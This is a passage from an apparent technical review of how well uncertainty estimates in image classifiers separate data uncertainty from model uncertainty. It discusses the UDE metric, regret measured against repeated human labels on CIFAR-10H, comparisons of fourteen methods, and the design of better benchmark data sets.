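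When de Jong and colleagues trained a deep ensemble from scratch on ImageNet, the UDE fell to 0.248. Model uncertainty behaved almost ideally. Its correlation with the error rate was within 0.03 of 1 when the amount of training data changed, and was only 0.015 in absolute value when label noise changed. Data uncertainty followed label noise, but it also had an absolute correlation of 0.947 with the error rate when only the amount of training data changed. Replacing mutual information with the average pairwise divergence made the separation worse, raising the UDE to 0.419.

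De Jong and colleagues also fine-tuned three networks on CIFAR-10 from the same pretrained weights. These networks disagreed very little, and each estimate responded strongly to both changes, which gave a UDE of 0.545. They warn that results for pretrained networks may not carry over to networks trained from scratch. This could affect the ImageNet results of Mucsányi and colleagues, but not their CIFAR-10 results, which also showed high correlations and which, according to de Jong and colleagues, came from a network trained from scratch.

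### Averages over a test set

The good result for model uncertainty on ImageNet is compatible with the high correlations across images, because de Jong and colleagues studied averages over the test set. If model uncertainty is $k$ times data uncertainty for every image, the two rank the images identically. But average model uncertainty will still behave as it should in both experiments if $k$ falls as the training set grows, and falls just enough to cancel the effect of label noise. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that good separation on average does not guarantee separation for individual inputs.

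The UDE also ignores the size of a change. If average data uncertainty rose from 0.100 to 0.101 in step with the error rate, the correlation would be 1, just as it would for a rise from 0.1 to 0.5. Toure and Stephens use a ratio that avoids this problem. They replace 10% to 50% of the training labels at random and divide the relative change in model uncertainty by the relative change in data uncertainty. If data uncertainty doubles and model uncertainty rises by 5%, the ratio is 0.05.

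*JUCAL* (2026), which calibrates the two parts of uncertainty jointly, partly checks the experiment with training set size. As training data increased, model uncertainty fell substantially on all six data sets with one version of its ensemble, and it fell on five of the six with another, which agrees with de Jong and colleagues. Data uncertainty usually showed no systematic tendency to fall, as one would want, but this does not rule out the rise that they observed. The check also did not vary label noise.

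### Regret measured against human labels

A test on individual images needs the true value of each part for every image. Paplhám and colleagues get these values from repeated human labels. They use CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They also use eight smaller collections, with subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL, which contains people's age guesses for photos of faces.

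If the vote shares for an image are its true class probabilities, their entropy is the true data uncertainty, and the KL divergence from them to the classifier's prediction is the regret under the log loss. On CIFAR-10H, the rank correlation between the entropy and the divergence was 0.87. Paplhám and colleagues therefore argue that a high correlation between the estimates may be accurate and does not prove that the formula failed. De Jong and colleagues make the same argument in a theorem. The theorem requires sufficiently accurate estimates, because weak correlations do not carry over from one pair of quantities to the next.

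The value of 0.87 depends on the classifiers as well as the images. Suppose a classifier trained on one label per image gives 0.999 to the first class for each of these three images:

| Human votes | True data uncertainty | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99/0.01 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| 0.90/0.10 | 0.325 | 0.367 |
| 0.50/0.50 | 0.693 | 2.761 |

The regret rises with human disagreement only because the classifier is overconfident. If the classifier had learned the vote shares, its regret would be zero for all three images. The other results of Paplhám and colleagues fit this explanation. Training on the vote shares instead of single labels lowered the correlation on all eight smaller data sets, to between −0.16 and 0.62. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation was only 0.22 for the 0/1 loss, which depends on the predicted class and not on the classifier's confidence.

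The objection to relying on correlation still holds, but it is strongest for CIFAR-10. Paplhám and colleagues did not measure regret on ImageNet, so they do not show that the ImageNet correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 are accurate.

### Fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H

Paplhám and colleagues tested how well each method's estimates identify inputs with high regret. They used the area under the risk-coverage curve, with regret in place of the error rate, normalised so that 0 is the best possible ordering and 1 is a random one. The table shows results under the log loss for seven of the fourteen methods. The first column gives the rank correlation between a method's two estimates.

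| Method | Correlation of estimates | Regret area, model uncertainty | Regret area, data uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.999 | 0.153 | 0.152 |
| SWAG | 0.946 | 0.246 | 0.217 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.923 | 0.476 | 0.466 |
| Dropout (rate 0.5) | 0.892 | 0.557 | 0.517 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.772 | 0.478 | 0.450 |
| Feature density with entropy | 0.643 | 0.438 | 0.520 |
| Natural posterior network | −0.625 | 1.858 | 0.526 |

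A lower correlation did not mean better estimates. The evidential network's two estimates were almost identical, and both ranked regret best. The natural posterior network, a Dirichlet-output method, had the lowest correlation, but its model uncertainty ranked regret much worse than a random order. These comparisons use the normalised area, which measures only the ranking. Before normalisation, the evidential network had the worst area of all fourteen methods because its predictions had such high regret.

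For thirteen of the fourteen methods, data uncertainty detected regret better than model uncertainty did, usually by a small margin. This is surprising because model uncertainty is the expected regret under the log loss. The exception was the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, which uses feature density instead of disagreement among sampled models. Regret here includes mistakes that all the sampled models share, which disagreement cannot reveal.

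The difference was much larger for the 0/1 loss. For the deep ensemble, the expected regret had a normalised area of 0.347, compared with 0.066 for one minus the maximum probability. The expected regret is zero whenever all five members choose the same class, so most images tie at zero. On CIFAR-10H, one minus the maximum probability, the simplest confidence score, was therefore better at finding avoidable errors than the expected regret, which was derived for that purpose.

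### Which tasks agree about the best method?

Paplhám and colleagues then ranked the fourteen methods by how well their model uncertainty performed on each of several tasks, and compared the rankings. On CIFAR-10H, the ranking for regret correlated at 0.96 with the ranking for selective prediction, but at only 0.18 with the ranking for near OOD detection and 0.04 with the ranking for far OOD detection. With fourteen methods, any correlation below 0.53 could be due to chance. SWAG ranked second for regret but eleventh for near OOD detection, while the deep ensemble ranked eighth for regret and first for near OOD detection.

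These differences are unlikely to come from random seeds, since the regret rankings from two seeds had a correlation of 0.93. They fit the earlier argument that the best OOD score is a density ratio, which does not depend on the classifier's loss. On APPA-REAL the rankings were more similar across tasks, and the regret ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the ranking for near OOD detection and 0.47 with the ranking for far OOD detection.

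How closely regret and selective prediction agree depends partly on the data. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up a median of 69% of the true expected loss, and the two ranked images almost identically. On Treeversity#6, a set of tree photographs, regret made up only 23% of the loss for networks trained on the vote shares, and the correlation between the rankings of methods by regret and by selective prediction fell to 0.25.

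Regret is also a poor guide to which images people should label next. Paplhám and colleagues selected images by their true regret, which no real system could measure. On the smaller image collections, this did about as well as random selection or worse, and standard scores from the same network did better in 79 of 81 comparisons. High regret at one image does not mean that labeling it would improve predictions elsewhere. Selecting by true regret did beat random selection on APPA-REAL.

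### Does combining the estimates help?

If data uncertainty and model uncertainty contain different useful information, a weighted sum of both should do better than either alone. Paplhám and colleagues test this with the Pareto gap. Their reject-option theorem gives the best weighting of the true data and model uncertainty for every pair of limits on risk and regret. The results of these ideal rules form a surface of coverage, risk and regret, where no rule can improve one of the three without worsening another.

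A method can use only its own estimates, so Paplhám and colleagues try many weights and thresholds for those estimates. For each point on the ideal surface, they find the nearest result that the method achieves. The Pareto gap is the average of these distances, counting only the respects in which the method does worse than the ideal. They scale it so that 0 is ideal and 1 is equivalent to a random order.

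On most of the data sets, the true risk and the regret rank images in a similar order, so one good score is nearly optimal for every pair of limits, and the test can't show whether a second score would help. The two orders clearly differ on two of the smaller data sets, Treeversity#6 and Pig, where the correlations between risk and regret are 0.52 and 0.50.

| Data set | Median gap, best weighted sum | Median reduction compared with best single estimate |
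|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.40 | 4% |
| Treeversity#6 | 0.28 | 9% |

A 4% reduction would shrink a gap of 0.42 to about 0.40, and even this comparison is biased in favour of the sum, because its weights come from the test set. Some methods gained more, up to 22% on Treeversity#6. The median gain on QualityMRI was 38%, but that data set has only about 250 images outside the test set, and the regret rankings from different seeds were unrelated.

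A small gain could mean that the two estimates rank inputs in the same order, or that they differ in ways unrelated to the true parts. On CIFAR-10H, the deep ensemble gained 2.6%. The two largest gains, 17% and 19.5%, came from feature density with entropy and the natural posterior network, both of which use a density model of the features. This somewhat supports Mucsányi and colleagues' suggestion to combine separate estimators. But the regular posterior network also uses a density model and gained only 2%, and the natural posterior network still had a gap of 0.28 after its large gain, slightly worse than the deep ensemble's 0.26.

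### What disagreement between people measures

All these comparisons treat the spread of human labels as the true data uncertainty. This is most convincing when people's opinions are the target, as in APPA-REAL, where the aim is to predict how old a face looks. It is less convincing when the image has a correct label that some people don't know.

*Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) illustrates this with photographs of wild animals. It uses the entropy of volunteers' labels to measure how difficult each image is, but takes the correct species from experts. If volunteers split evenly between two antelope species that any expert can tell apart, the image contains enough information to identify the species. The disagreement comes from the volunteers' lack of knowledge, and counting it as data uncertainty would wrongly imply that a better-trained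 classifier could not avoid the error.

People can also agree on a label when the classifier's uncertainty is justified. De Jong and colleagues note that users often have access to more features than the model does. A doctor who has read the patient's history may be sure of a diagnosis that the scan alone leaves uncertain. And if all the annotators share a misconception, they will agree on the wrong label.

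Even suitable annotators provide only a sample of the labels people would choose. If 1% of people would choose a second label, the chance that none of fifty annotators chooses it is 61%. If people are evenly split between two labels for an image, the vote share from fifty annotators has a standard error of 0.07.

This noise can also raise the correlation between the two true parts, because Paplhám and colleagues compute both from the same votes. Suppose a classifier gives 0.999 to "cat" for two equally clear pictures of cats. If all fifty people choose "cat" for the first picture, its entropy is zero and its regret is 0.001. If one of the fifty clicks "dog" by mistake for the second, that vote raises its entropy to 0.098 and its regret to 0.041. It is unclear how much this contributes to the correlation of 0.87, but one could find out by computing the entropy from half of the votes and the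 regret from the other half.

### References that do not depend on annotators

*Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that existing data sets do not provide the true data uncertainty, and uses computer simulations of materials alongside APPA-REAL. The noise in the simulations is known exactly, as it is in Wizgall and colleagues' benchmark with known posteriors.

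*Arctique* (2024) does something similar with artificial tissue images. Each image comes with exact labels, and the researchers switch the class labels of individual cells at random. As expected, predictive uncertainty rose with the noise, and most of it was data uncertainty. However, a large share of data uncertainty does not show that the two parts are separate.

*How Certain are Uncertainty Estimates?* (2024) estimates forest biomass from data with known noise. More training data improved two methods' estimates of data uncertainty, raising the share of variation they explained from 0.971 to 0.976 in one and from 0.978 to 0.980 in the other. The paper concludes that these methods could barely separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but the improvement is small, and any estimate should get better with more data. The improvement would show a failure of separation only if a lack of data shifted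 the estimates systematically.

For real data, Jiménez and colleagues train five networks on all 1,206,737 observations of a regression data set and use their estimate of the noise as the reference. They compare it with the estimate from networks trained on 1% of the data. This requires no annotators, but any bias that remains with the full data will also be in the reference.

### What a decisive data set would need

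Paplhám and colleagues call for new data sets with repeated labels on which risk and regret differ. Such a data set would need plenty of images in all four cells of this table:

| | Classifier predicts the vote shares well | Classifier predicts them badly |
|---|---|---|
| People agree | Low data uncertainty, low regret | Low data uncertainty, high regret |
| People disagree | High data uncertainty, low regret | High data uncertainty, high regret |

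When the two true parts are strongly correlated, most images are in the top left and bottom right cells, where one score is enough. Removing most training examples of some clearly recognisable objects could fill the top right cell. Filling the bottom left cell requires many examples of certain ambiguous images, with several labels for each, so that the classifier can learn how people's votes divide.

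The annotators should see exactly what the classifier receives, and the training labels should come from the same group of people. Otherwise the noise in the votes comes from a different source than the noise the classifier learned. Each test image also needs enough votes to split into two halves. With fifty votes, the vote share in each half would still have a standard error of 0.10 for an image whose votes are evenly divided.

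An easier option is to apply the two changes made by de Jong and colleagues to different parts of a single data set, shuffling a known share of labels for some types of image, removing training examples of others, and leaving the rest unchanged. The experimenter would then know which images should have high data uncertainty and which should have high model uncertainty, and could check whether the two estimates separate these groups.
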